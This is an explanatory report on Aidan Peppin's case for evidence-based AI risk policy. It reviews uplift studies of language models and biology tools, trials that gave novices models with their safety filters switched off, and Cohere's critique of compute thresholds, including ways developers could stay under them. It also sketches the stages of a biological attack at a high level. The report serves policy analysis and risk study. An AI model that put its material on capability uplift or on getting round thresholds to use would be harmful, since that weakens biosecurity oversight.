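# Aidan Peppin's case for evidence-based AI risk policy

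## Who is Aidan Peppin, and what does the argument for evidence-based AI policy say?

Aidan Peppin is a social scientist who works on AI policy. Peppin researched public attitudes to technology at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group in London, and then led policy and responsible AI at the research lab of Cohere. Cohere is a Canadian company that develops large language models (LLMs), which answer questions and write text. While at Cohere, Peppin co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the evidence on whether AI makes biological attacks easier.

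The position behind that work can be called evidence-based AI policy, the view that AI rules should rest on tested findings about how harm occurs and how likely it is. This view seems uncontroversial until it is applied to extreme risks. In October 2023 a White House executive order, since rescinded, singled out biological threats as a focus for testing AI models. The EU's AI Act also mentions biological risks, and government delegations discussed them at the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Peppin and the other authors wanted to know what evidence supported this attention.

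### From public attitudes to AI policy

Peppin trained in sociology. In MyData's *Aidan Peppin*, a speaker biography for a 2020 conference, Peppin describes a background in the humanities and social science, a master's degree from the London School of Economics, and a research and policy job at Wellcome, a global health charity. By 2022 Peppin was Public Participation & Research Lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's speaker biography, *Aidan Peppin*. Peppin had led work there on the Citizens' Biometrics Council, in which members of the public deliberated on technologies such as facial recognition, and was running a national poll on AI with The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's institute for data science and AI.

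In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute published *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey of 4,010 British adults conducted in November and December 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks into the fieldwork. The researchers described 17 specific uses of AI and asked each person about nine of them, whereas earlier polls had tended to ask about AI in general, which few people can define. Opinion varied a great deal between uses, and people often saw benefits in a use while also having concerns about it. Nine in ten thought it beneficial to use AI to detect cancer risk, yet 56% worried that doctors would rely on it too much. Driverless cars concerned 72%, and autonomous weapons 71%. Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% chose laws and regulations.

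A poll like this is evidence about what people want from rules, but it cannot show how likely a driverless car is to crash. Peppin's later work is about evidence of the second kind, though it still looks at particular uses before judging the technology. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer with Peppin's name on its contact page, says that a model that searches a historical archive poses different risks from a similar model that summarises hospital patients' notes.

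That contact page, from July 2024, lists Peppin as Policy and Responsible AI Lead at Cohere For AI, the lab that Cohere later renamed Cohere Labs. Peppin's most recent dated affiliation, from June 2025, is "Cohere and Cohere Labs" in London.

### The works and Peppin's part in them

Three publications carry the argument, and Peppin's share in them differs.

- The biorisk review has 13 authors, with Peppin first. It appeared online in December 2024. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, revised it for FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Among other changes, they added advice that analysts should draw on expertise in biology and risk management.
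- The threshold primer is unsigned. It concerns compute thresholds, which are legal or policy lines, set by the amount of arithmetic used in training, above which a model faces extra duties. For technical detail it relies on a longer essay by Sara Hooker, then head of the lab. Peppin is the contact, which suggests responsibility for the document but doesn't establish who wrote which part, so its claims belong to Cohere.
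- *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) has 16 authors, and Peppin is one of five who share first authorship. They describe a gap between a few globally dominant languages and the rest, both in what models can do and in how safely they behave, and recommend that policymakers support the creation of multilingual datasets.

The lab's other primers on language cover similar ground. Cohere Labs' *The AI Language Gap* (2024) credits only the "Cohere Labs team", and Cohere For AI's *Translating Safety* points out that safety training is mostly in English, which leaves many risks unaddressed for speakers of other languages. Both are better attributed to the lab than to Peppin.

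The language papers matter to the wider case because they describe a safety problem in models people already use. Testing a model's safeguards in English gives developers little evidence of how well the same safeguards work in other languages. People on Peppin's side of the debate argue that this sort of problem gets neglected when attention goes to more speculative dangers.

There is little record of Peppin's talks. In Cohere Labs' *AI & Technical Governance Series*, Peppin hosted a conversation on "Tangible trustworthiness for AI systems" with Bran Knowles, a professor of sociotechnical systems at Lancaster University, and Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The public description includes none of Peppin's own views, and hosting a discussion doesn't imply agreement with the guests. This report therefore relies on Peppin's written work for the argument.

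Cohere has a commercial stake in how governments regulate models. Four of the biorisk review's 13 authors worked for model developers (three at Cohere, one at the French company Mistral AI), and the other nine were at universities or the Ada Lovelace Institute. Cohere's stake is a reason to examine the reasoning closely, but it doesn't make the conclusion false.

### Four terms, with phishing as the example

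The argument depends on four terms, which are easier to understand through an example from email fraud than one from biology. In phishing, a criminal pretends to be someone the recipient trusts, such as their bank, and asks for a password. Suppose somebody claims that AI models will make phishing worse.

A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to a particular harm. In phishing, for example, a criminal collects addresses, writes a message, gets it past the spam filter, persuades someone to type in a password, and moves the money before the bank notices. Researchers can test a claim about AI once it is tied to a specific step. Testing whether AI makes messages more persuasive takes a different experiment from testing whether it lets one criminal send far more of them.

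*Uplift* is the measured improvement in a person's performance at a harmful task when an AI system helps. To measure it, researchers could split volunteers at random into two groups. One group writes phishing emails using a search engine and old templates, and the other uses those plus an AI model. The researchers then send the emails to people who have agreed to take part in the study. If each group's emails reach 500 people, and 20 give up a password to the group without AI and 30 to the group with it, the success rate rises from 4% to 6%, an uplift of two percentage points.

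*Marginal risk* is the risk an AI system adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools such as the internet. If one stolen password in ten leads to a theft, the emails written without AI lead to two thefts and those written with it lead to three, so the marginal risk is one theft per 500 delivered emails. If the researchers had left out the group without AI, they would have counted three thefts and might have attributed all of them to the model.

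There can be uplift without marginal risk. If the criminals have only enough bank accounts to move the proceeds of two thefts, the extra passwords are useless to them, so the marginal risk is zero even though the uplift is real.

A small study can also be falsely reassuring, because finding no significant uplift does not show that there is none. With the same invented numbers, if the model made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this wide about one time in seven. Researchers who use the customary cut-off of one in twenty would have to report "no statistically significant uplift", even though the real effect might be a 50% increase in victims.

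*Frontier risk* is severe harm expected mainly from the most capable general-purpose models. An example would be a system that ran an entire phishing campaign by itself and used the stolen passwords to shut down a hospital network, if only the most capable models could do this. Writing a convincing phishing email doesn't count, because small, cheap models can do it. Some frontier risks may have strong evidence behind them and others very little.

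### The argument in premises

No single publication sets out the whole argument. Pieced together from the biorisk review and the threshold primer, it goes roughly like this:

1. A claim that an AI system raises a risk needs a sound threat model and a robust test of that threat model.
2. The test must measure marginal risk, which means comparing the AI system with the tools people already have.
3. Safety staff and regulators have limited time, so work on one risk displaces work on another.
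4. Therefore rules should follow the risks that pass the test.

The first premise comes almost directly from the opening of the biorisk review, where Peppin and colleagues ask whether current threat models are sound and whether the methods for testing them are robust. They want both. An untested threat model is only plausible, and a regulator can learn little from a high score on, say, a biology exam unless someone can explain how the knowledge would get an attacker past the next obstacle. They also want the threat model to specify which type of AI it concerns, since a chatbot and a model that designs proteins would contribute to an attack in different ways. For tests to be robust, they ask for clear controls and "high ecological validity", meaning test conditions that resemble the real situation.

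The main text of the review calls for ordinary scientific standards, but its conclusion opens with a stricter one, Carl Sagan's line that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Under ordinary standards, a claim about AI and bioweapons needs the same kind of support as a claim about AI and fraud. Sagan's standard requires more support for the bioweapons claim, at least if one already regards it as extraordinary, and the two sides disagree in large part about whether it is. The argument is more defensible with the ordinary standard.

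The second premise draws on earlier work on marginal risk by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, and on a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and others about openly released models. Kapoor is also an author of the biorisk review. Peppin and colleagues ask whether access to an LLM gives an attacker more than the internet already does, and they fault an early experiment for leaving out that comparison.

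A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. If each model in a steadily improving series is compared with the previous year's, every release might look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Comparing each model with the internet alone would capture that accumulated risk. Peppin and colleagues mostly use the internet as their baseline, but their phrase "existing available tools" could also include earlier models.

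The third premise comes from Cohere, which argues in its primer that regulators who must scrutinise too many models will be overwhelmed. It also argues that badly aimed rules could force companies' safety teams to put "hypothetical and un-evidenced risks" ahead of tangible ones such as bias, misinformation and toxic representations. Cohere gives no figures for how many hours such rules consume or what safety teams dropped in order to comply, though it is easy to believe that time is short. This is a noticeable gap in an argument about evidence, because if the extra duties took little time, the third premise would support the conclusion much less.

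The argument is also missing a step between its premises and its conclusion. A regulator could accept that tests should be sound, that they should measure marginal risk, and that staff time is scarce, yet still spend some of that time on a poorly tested danger because the possible harm is enormous. To rule this out, the argument needs a further premise, such as that the quality of the evidence should count for more in setting priorities than the size of the worst case. Neither publication defends that premise at any length, and it is the one a cautious regulator is most likely to reject.

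### What the argument leaves open

Peppin and colleagues conclude that biological harm from AI is "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and write that dismissing AI's potential to add to biological risk "would be irresponsible". They assessed the models and studies available when they wrote, and say they draw no conclusions about future models. They call for continual assessment of new generations of AI systems, particularly those trained on biological data.

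Cohere also didn't call for governments to abandon compute thresholds. After summarizing their drawbacks in the primer, Cohere concedes that these don't make thresholds "entirely without merit". Its suggestions include additional measures to use alongside training compute.

The recommendations in the biorisk review distinguish a risk that nobody has tested properly from one that tests have failed to support, though the simple version of the argument would leave both without rules. Peppin and colleagues want policy to go towards building more precise threat models and better experiments, and they advise against mandating assessments that lack rigour. An untested risk would therefore still receive public money and researchers' time, but new duties for developers would wait for the results. How reasonable that wait is depends on how long good experiments take compared with how fast the models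 improve.

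## What did the evidence on AI and biological risk show, and what has changed since?

Peppin's work applies the argument most fully to biological risk. In their December 2024 review, Peppin and colleagues examined two threat models. In the first, a large language model helps someone gather information and plan an attack. In the second, a *biological tool*, an AI model trained on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences, helps someone design a more harmful agent. In the 2025 conference version, they explain that they chose these two because people in AI policy discussed them most. Peppin and colleagues found little evidence that the AI models of the time posed either threat.

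### The four studies of language models

The evidence on the first threat model came from four red-teaming studies, in which participants play the attacker and try to work out a plan. The largest is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which tested GPT-4. The others are a 2023 exercise that Soice and colleagues ran with students, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND Corporation, and a test that Anthropic reported when it released its Claude 3 models.

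| Study | Participants | Internet-only comparison? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | 9 to 12 undergraduates | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI | 50 biology PhDs and 50 students | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic (Claude 3) | Not specified | Yes | Minor uplift, significance unclear |

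Soice and colleagues wrote that LLMs would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory training. But their early experiment had no group that worked with the internet alone, an omission that Peppin and colleagues criticize. RAND and OpenAI included such a group, randomly assigning people to use either the internet plus a model or the internet alone.

Peppin and colleagues write in the caption to their table of these studies that every study with an internet comparison found "a non-significant increase in risk due to LLMs". But in the same table they call the significance of the Claude 3 result unclear, and the inconsistency remains in the 2025 version. The caption may still be right, though readers couldn't have confirmed that from the review. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares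 uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists the Claude 3 test as a trial of 30 experts in three groups with no significant uplift.

The four studies are also less independent than they look. Peppin and colleagues point out that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of them.

### How large an effect could the studies detect?

As in the phishing example, a small study can miss a real effect. A study's *power* is its chance of detecting one, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest effect that a study can detect with 80% power is roughly

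d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

Here *d* is the gap between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the cut-off for significance at the usual 5% level, and 0.84, the allowance for 80% power.

OpenAI analysed participants with PhDs and students separately and gave GPT-4 to half of each, which left 25 people per group. With groups that small, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was about 0.79 standard deviations (2.8 × √0.08). An effect that large would mean the average participant with GPT-4 outscored nearly four in five of those without it. To reliably detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, OpenAI would have needed about 174 people per group.

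In practice the test was probably even less sensitive, because OpenAI compared five measures across five tasks and two cohorts and used a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons. If it counted all fifty, the smallest detectable effect rises to about 1.1, even though its tests looked only for improvement. OpenAI itself says the study could detect only very large effects.

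OpenAI observed an average gain in accuracy, on a ten-point scale, of 0.88 for the PhDs and 0.25 for the students. According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, without correcting for the other comparisons. This is weak evidence, since corrections exist to stop researchers from picking whichever test gives a significant result. Still, OpenAI interpreted its results as a sign that GPT-4 without its safeguards may help experts find information about biological threats, and it warned that in safety testing a missed danger can do more harm than a false alarm. Peppin and colleagues report the statistical result but omit OpenAI's interpretation.

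The 45 participants in RAND's study worked in teams, so the study had less statistical power than if they had worked individually. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists it as 15 teams with a p-value of 0.64. Even with the teams split as evenly as possible, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 1.4 standard deviations.

The studies make it unlikely that the models of 2023 and early 2024 provided a dramatic uplift, but they don't rule out a moderate one. Peppin and colleagues are justified in saying that the literature "does not support" the claim of significant added risk. Elsewhere they say the evidence suggests that LLMs do not meaningfully increase the risk, but the studies are too small to show that.

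### The biorisk chain

Peppin and colleagues made a second argument that didn't depend on these experiments. The *biorisk chain* is the sequence of stages that must all succeed before a biological attack causes harm. In the version they take from Sandberg and Nelson (2020), someone forms a malicious or reckless intention, develops an idea, turns it into biological data, makes a live agent from the data, grows and tests it, and releases it. Information helps mostly with the early stages. The later ones require equipment, materials and hands-on skill, and the review cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study linking better information to success in the later stages.

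A made-up example shows the limits of this argument. If an attacker has a 50% chance of producing a sound plan and a 1% chance of completing all the later steps, the overall chance of success is 0.5%. A chatbot that guaranteed a sound plan would double that to 1%, although the risk would still be low, as Peppin and colleagues say. The chatbot would add no risk only if some later step were practically impossible for the people it helps, so much depends on how hard laboratory work is for beginners and whether AI makes it easier.

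The review makes a similar case about biological AI tools. Protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold were less useful in drug design than structures found by experiment. Data for training such tools is expensive and often proprietary. Using the tools well takes expertise, so the danger comes mainly from states and other sophisticated users. Peppin and colleagues knew of no case in which misuse of such a tool had caused real harm.

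A table of the skills and resources needed to make various kinds of pathogen has a caption stating that AI biological tools do not overcome these barriers. The table is weaker support for that claim than it looks. It is adapted from a 2018 report by the US National Academies, published before most of these tools, so it can describe the barriers but not how the tools affect them.

Peppin and colleagues end with three recommendations. They call for more precise threat models and better experiments. They want analysts to study the whole chain of risk, including materials, skills and facilities, as well as a model's knowledge of biology. They also want analysts to focus on models built or adapted for biology rather than on all general-purpose models.

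### Novices in the laboratory

The best test of the chain argument so far is a randomised trial of the kind the review asked for. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Everyone worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

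Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three tasks that made up the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and practised forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. In an essay published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organisers writes that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat because of the results. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. They did not face some of the obstacles a real attacker would, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

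All of this favours Peppin and colleagues, but the trial has the same weakness as the studies they reviewed. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The LLM group tended to do better on the secondary measures, with higher success rates on four of the five tasks and a lead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis devised after seeing the data. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results best fit a modest benefit, but they are also consistent with none.

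Two earlier laboratory pilots add little. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists one with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and one with ten, whose results tended to favour the AI group.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, used the participants' notebooks and chat logs to investigate why the LLMs helped so little. It found a cause other than *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people pick up only by doing, which better chatbots might not do much to supply. One task began with a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer, and the models often got it wrong. According to the original records, 56 people had chosen correctly and only 12 of them, about 21%, then succeeded at the bench. By the new count,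 only 29 took a workable plan into the laboratory, which would make the success rate 41%.

The higher figure may overstate the novices' ability, since those who spotted the right plan may also have been the more capable ones. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* and argue that inexperience is a poor safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. If they are right, the later stages of the chain give less protection than the review assumed.

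### Expert-level scores on a computer

Results from computer-based tests look very different. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. Peppin and colleagues cite the test in the 2025 version of their review as a possible method for future work, but they don't report o3's result.

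Scores have since risen across many models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 models on a related test about human pathogens. All 13 scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the experts' 31%.

People also do better with these models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on biology problems at a computer. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with LLMs also beat experts who had used the internet. The study was small, with ten people doing the written tests and 47 the programming tasks, but the effect is far too large to attribute to chance. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices did not make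 full use of them.

This is the clearest evidence against the review's position on information. Peppin and colleagues had cited a US commission's view that LLMs offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet. That may have been true in January 2024, but it is hard to defend for the models of 2025, at least when it comes to answering difficult questions correctly. Later evidence gives more support to the review's warning about judging risk from biology scores. Some of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested were also used in the laboratory trial, where the benefit was modest at most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, also calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital work. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported in October that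 the UK AI Security Institute had found that models answered biology questions better than before but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

### Developers' decisions

In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which set stricter protections than it had applied to earlier models. According to Zhang and colleagues, one reason was a trial in which the model gave novices notable help planning how to acquire biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4.

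This is thin support by the review's own standards. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier trials of this kind as extremely small, with eight to ten people, and the comparison lists only descriptive statistics for this one. The trial also tested plans, which come early in the chain. Anthropic's decision shows that the company took the risk seriously enough to accept some drawbacks, but it isn't a separate measurement of the risk. The same is true of OpenAI's statement in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it won't wait for a biological incident before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. That policy for acting under uncertainty is compatible with almost any estimate of the danger.

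Some of this change had begun when Peppin and colleagues revised their paper. They added that OpenAI had judged its "deep research" system able to help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that Anthropic had found Claude 3.7 Sonnet starting to match or exceed people on several biology tests. Anthropic had cautioned that such scores might not carry over to the real world. Peppin and colleagues agreed, and still concluded that the danger lay in the future.

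### AI-designed genomes

Biological tools have advanced more than the review's account of their weaknesses suggested they would. In September 2025 researchers reported that an AI model had designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of them worked. The journal *Science* published the study in 2026. Tom's Hardware put the number of new viruses at 16 in *AI creates 16 new viruses that never existed in nature*. Igiogbe (2026) explains in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* that the researchers used a much-studied virus that cannot infect humans as the template, then picked the most promising designs and built them in the laboratory. Words (2026) reports in *AI medicine breakthrough* that by November 2026 scientists had used AI-designed viruses to treat a patient with a life-threatening bacterial infection.

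The novelty of the designs is disputed. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a pseudonymous blogger with an academic background in bacteriophages, compares the work to training a language model on many copies of one famous poem, giving it the opening line, and admiring the near-copy it produces. On that view, the model mostly reproduced a virus from its training data. Even so, eukaryote wants this line of research to stop while the results are still modest.

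The episode partly supports Peppin and colleagues. Specialists did the work in a well-equipped laboratory, as Peppin and colleagues had said would be necessary, and the result supports their advice to watch models built for biology. But their review described these tools as "brittle", and that word no longer fits a system that can produce a working genome, even one close to a known template.

The review was also reassuring because only experts could use such tools, but LLMs are starting to change that. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can now do some biological design work, making these tools usable by more people. This combines the two threat models that Peppin and colleagues had assessed separately. They had also mentioned a third, the misuse of automated laboratories, but found no public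 experiments on it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology and software, now provides an early one. An OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully assembled DNA. The procedure was routine and far from building a weapon, but it would otherwise have required a trained person.

Trained scientists may have more to gain from AI than novices do, because they can recognise a wrong answer and already have laboratory skills. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that the company found concerning (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The large laboratory trial tested only beginners. In METR's essay, the organiser calls for researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but expects these to be much harder to run, because expert teams are hard to recruit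 and success is hard to define when the research is new.

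## Why does Peppin's work question compute thresholds, and do the objections hold?

Nobody can run an eight-week laboratory trial on every new model, so regulators need a quicker way to decide which ones to examine. In 2023 and 2024, the White House and the EU both chose the amount of computation used in training. Cohere criticized that choice in *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer that lists Peppin as its contact. The primer's technical arguments draw on Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), an essay that Peppin proofread and gave feedback on.

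### How the thresholds work

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a thousand of these chips would take about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Real training runs would take longer because they don't run each chip at full speed.

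The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and hacking.

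### Cohere's objections

Using compute to find dangerous models makes sense if more compute means a more capable model and a more capable model means a more dangerous one. Cohere disputes both assumptions.

On the first, it points out that developers can improve a model with cleaner data, better fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or a new design, often with little extra compute. Hooker reports that the average score of the best small models on a public leaderboard roughly doubled in two years, from 39% to 77%. These models had up to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. This comparison holds model size constant but not compute, because a developer can train a small model for longer on more text, so some of the improvement may have come from extra compute.

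On the second step, Cohere argues that a model's danger also depends on what is in its training data, where people use it and how much safety training it has had. A threshold treats two models with equal FLOP alike even if only one has had safety training. Cohere compares this to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, without considering whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a dangling live wire. The comparison is fair, but electrical codes do apply stricter rules to high-voltage equipment, and a rough measure like compute can likewise be a good reason to look more closely at a model.

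Cohere also objects that FLOP are hard to count. A *mixture of experts* is a model that sends each input to only some of its parts, and the 2024 rules didn't specify whether to count the training of every part or only of those in use. If one company fine-tunes another's model, someone has to add up the compute both used. Developers can also use compute after training, for example by having a model write many answers and pick the best. Heim and Koessler cite research suggesting that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

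Some kinds of model need far more compute than others. Models that cover more languages need more, so a single threshold could burden developers of multilingual models, including Cohere, even if those models are no more dangerous. Biological tools need much less, which matters for biological risk because Peppin and colleagues had advised analysts to concentrate on models built for biology. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, searched for biological models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none.

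The lower American threshold for biology was meant to address this, but Hooker found problems with it too. One protein model had already exceeded it by a factor of six without looking clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid it by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, so that the general threshold, which is a thousand times higher, would apply instead.

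### Testing the Falcon example

To show that bigger models aren't always better, Cohere points out that Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. The thresholds count FLOP, though, and a standard approximation gives the total for each model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. During training, the model performs about two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

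| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |

Epoch AI gives the same figure for the smaller Llama model. Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute. It has only about one twenty-second as many parameters, but Meta trained it on more than four times as much text. Parameter counts are even more misleading as a guide to compute in Cohere's other example, where the weaker model is BLOOM. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters but trained on only about 366 billion tokens, so it used roughly half as much compute as Llama 3 8B.

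A fivefold saving is still large, and Meta's engineers showed it was possible only seven months after Falcon's release. The example is good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, since later models can do more with the same FLOP. But it doesn't show that compute is uninformative about models of the same generation. Neither model came close to a legal threshold, as Falcon used only 38% of the EU's figure.

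Within a generation of models, compute predicts capability fairly well. Meta's three main Llama 3 models used about 7 × 10²³, 6 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the ones with more compute did better. Epoch AI also estimated models' compute from their test scores. On models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small when the models' compute varies more than fiftyfold. However, the method would have wrongly put Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B above 10²⁵ FLOP, and its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high. Compute can separate small models from very large ones, but it is much less informative about models near the threshold.

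### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who reply directly to Hooker, agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They defend it only as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should look at. Tests would then determine what safeguards those models need.

Compute has several advantages for that job. Developers can estimate it before training, and cloud companies can help check the figure. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares small developers. The threshold is also hard to cheat, since a developer who cuts compute to stay below it will usually end up with a worse model.

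*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the AI news publication Transformer, adds that the obvious alternative, measuring dangerous capabilities directly without first filtering which models to test, would make every startup pay for tests that only large companies can easily afford. This is a good reply to anyone who wants rules based on tested evidence, because somebody has to decide which models to test.

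If a compute threshold covers a harmless model, the burden on its developer depends on what the law requires. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that if developers only have to register their models, a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork. They accept that compute is a weaker basis for restricting how a model is used. The EU's duties fall between these two, since evaluations and security measures take more work than registration.

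Cohere concedes much of this, listing several of the same advantages and accepting that high thresholds are "sensible" if the aim is to prepare for future risks. Most of its proposals would supplement compute or improve how regulators count it. Hooker is harsher and concludes that thresholds, as governments have implemented them, are "likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Heim and Koessler object that Hooker misdescribes the laws, and their objection has some merit for the EU. Exceeding the 10²⁵ threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can contest it with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. In principle, the Act can therefore correct both errors that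 worry Cohere, including harmless models above the threshold and missing dangerous ones below it. It can correct the second only if officials notice the dangerous model.

### Compute after the main training run

Cohere's objection about how to count compute has gained more force since 2024 than its other objections. That year, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and the largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14%.

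Then developers began training models to reason through problems at length. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind staff in 2025, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch estimates that the additional training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, so even an improvement that large would hardly change a model's FLOP count. The newest model may not even have the largest pre-training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's estimate that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor.

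*Distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar problem. The small model benefits from the compute used to train the larger one, but Epoch AI notes that regulators typically count only the compute used to train the small model itself.

Heim later contributed to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a report for the European Commission's research centre that moved closer to Cohere's position. In it, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) write that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They recommend counting, by default, all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters, but they still consider compute the best measure available before release.

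Counting training compute more accurately wouldn't capture the compute spent while a model is in use. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to this compute. In one illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ FLOP of training in a system that reasons for longer or makes many attempts, which would put the second system far below the EU threshold. That system would also cost more per use, which limits misuse by people without much money but not by governments or large companies.

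### Cohere's alternatives

Cohere proposes replacing fixed thresholds with moving ones, for instance by scrutinizing the models that score in the upper percentiles on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Hooker suggests scrutinizing the top 5 to 10% of models each year, ranked on an index that combines several measures. One argument for this is that fixed thresholds suit stable, bell-shaped quantities such as birth weight, while compute is heavily skewed and changes quickly. The rapid change matters more than the skew. Speed limits, another of Hooker's examples, work because a given speed is about as dangerous this year as last.

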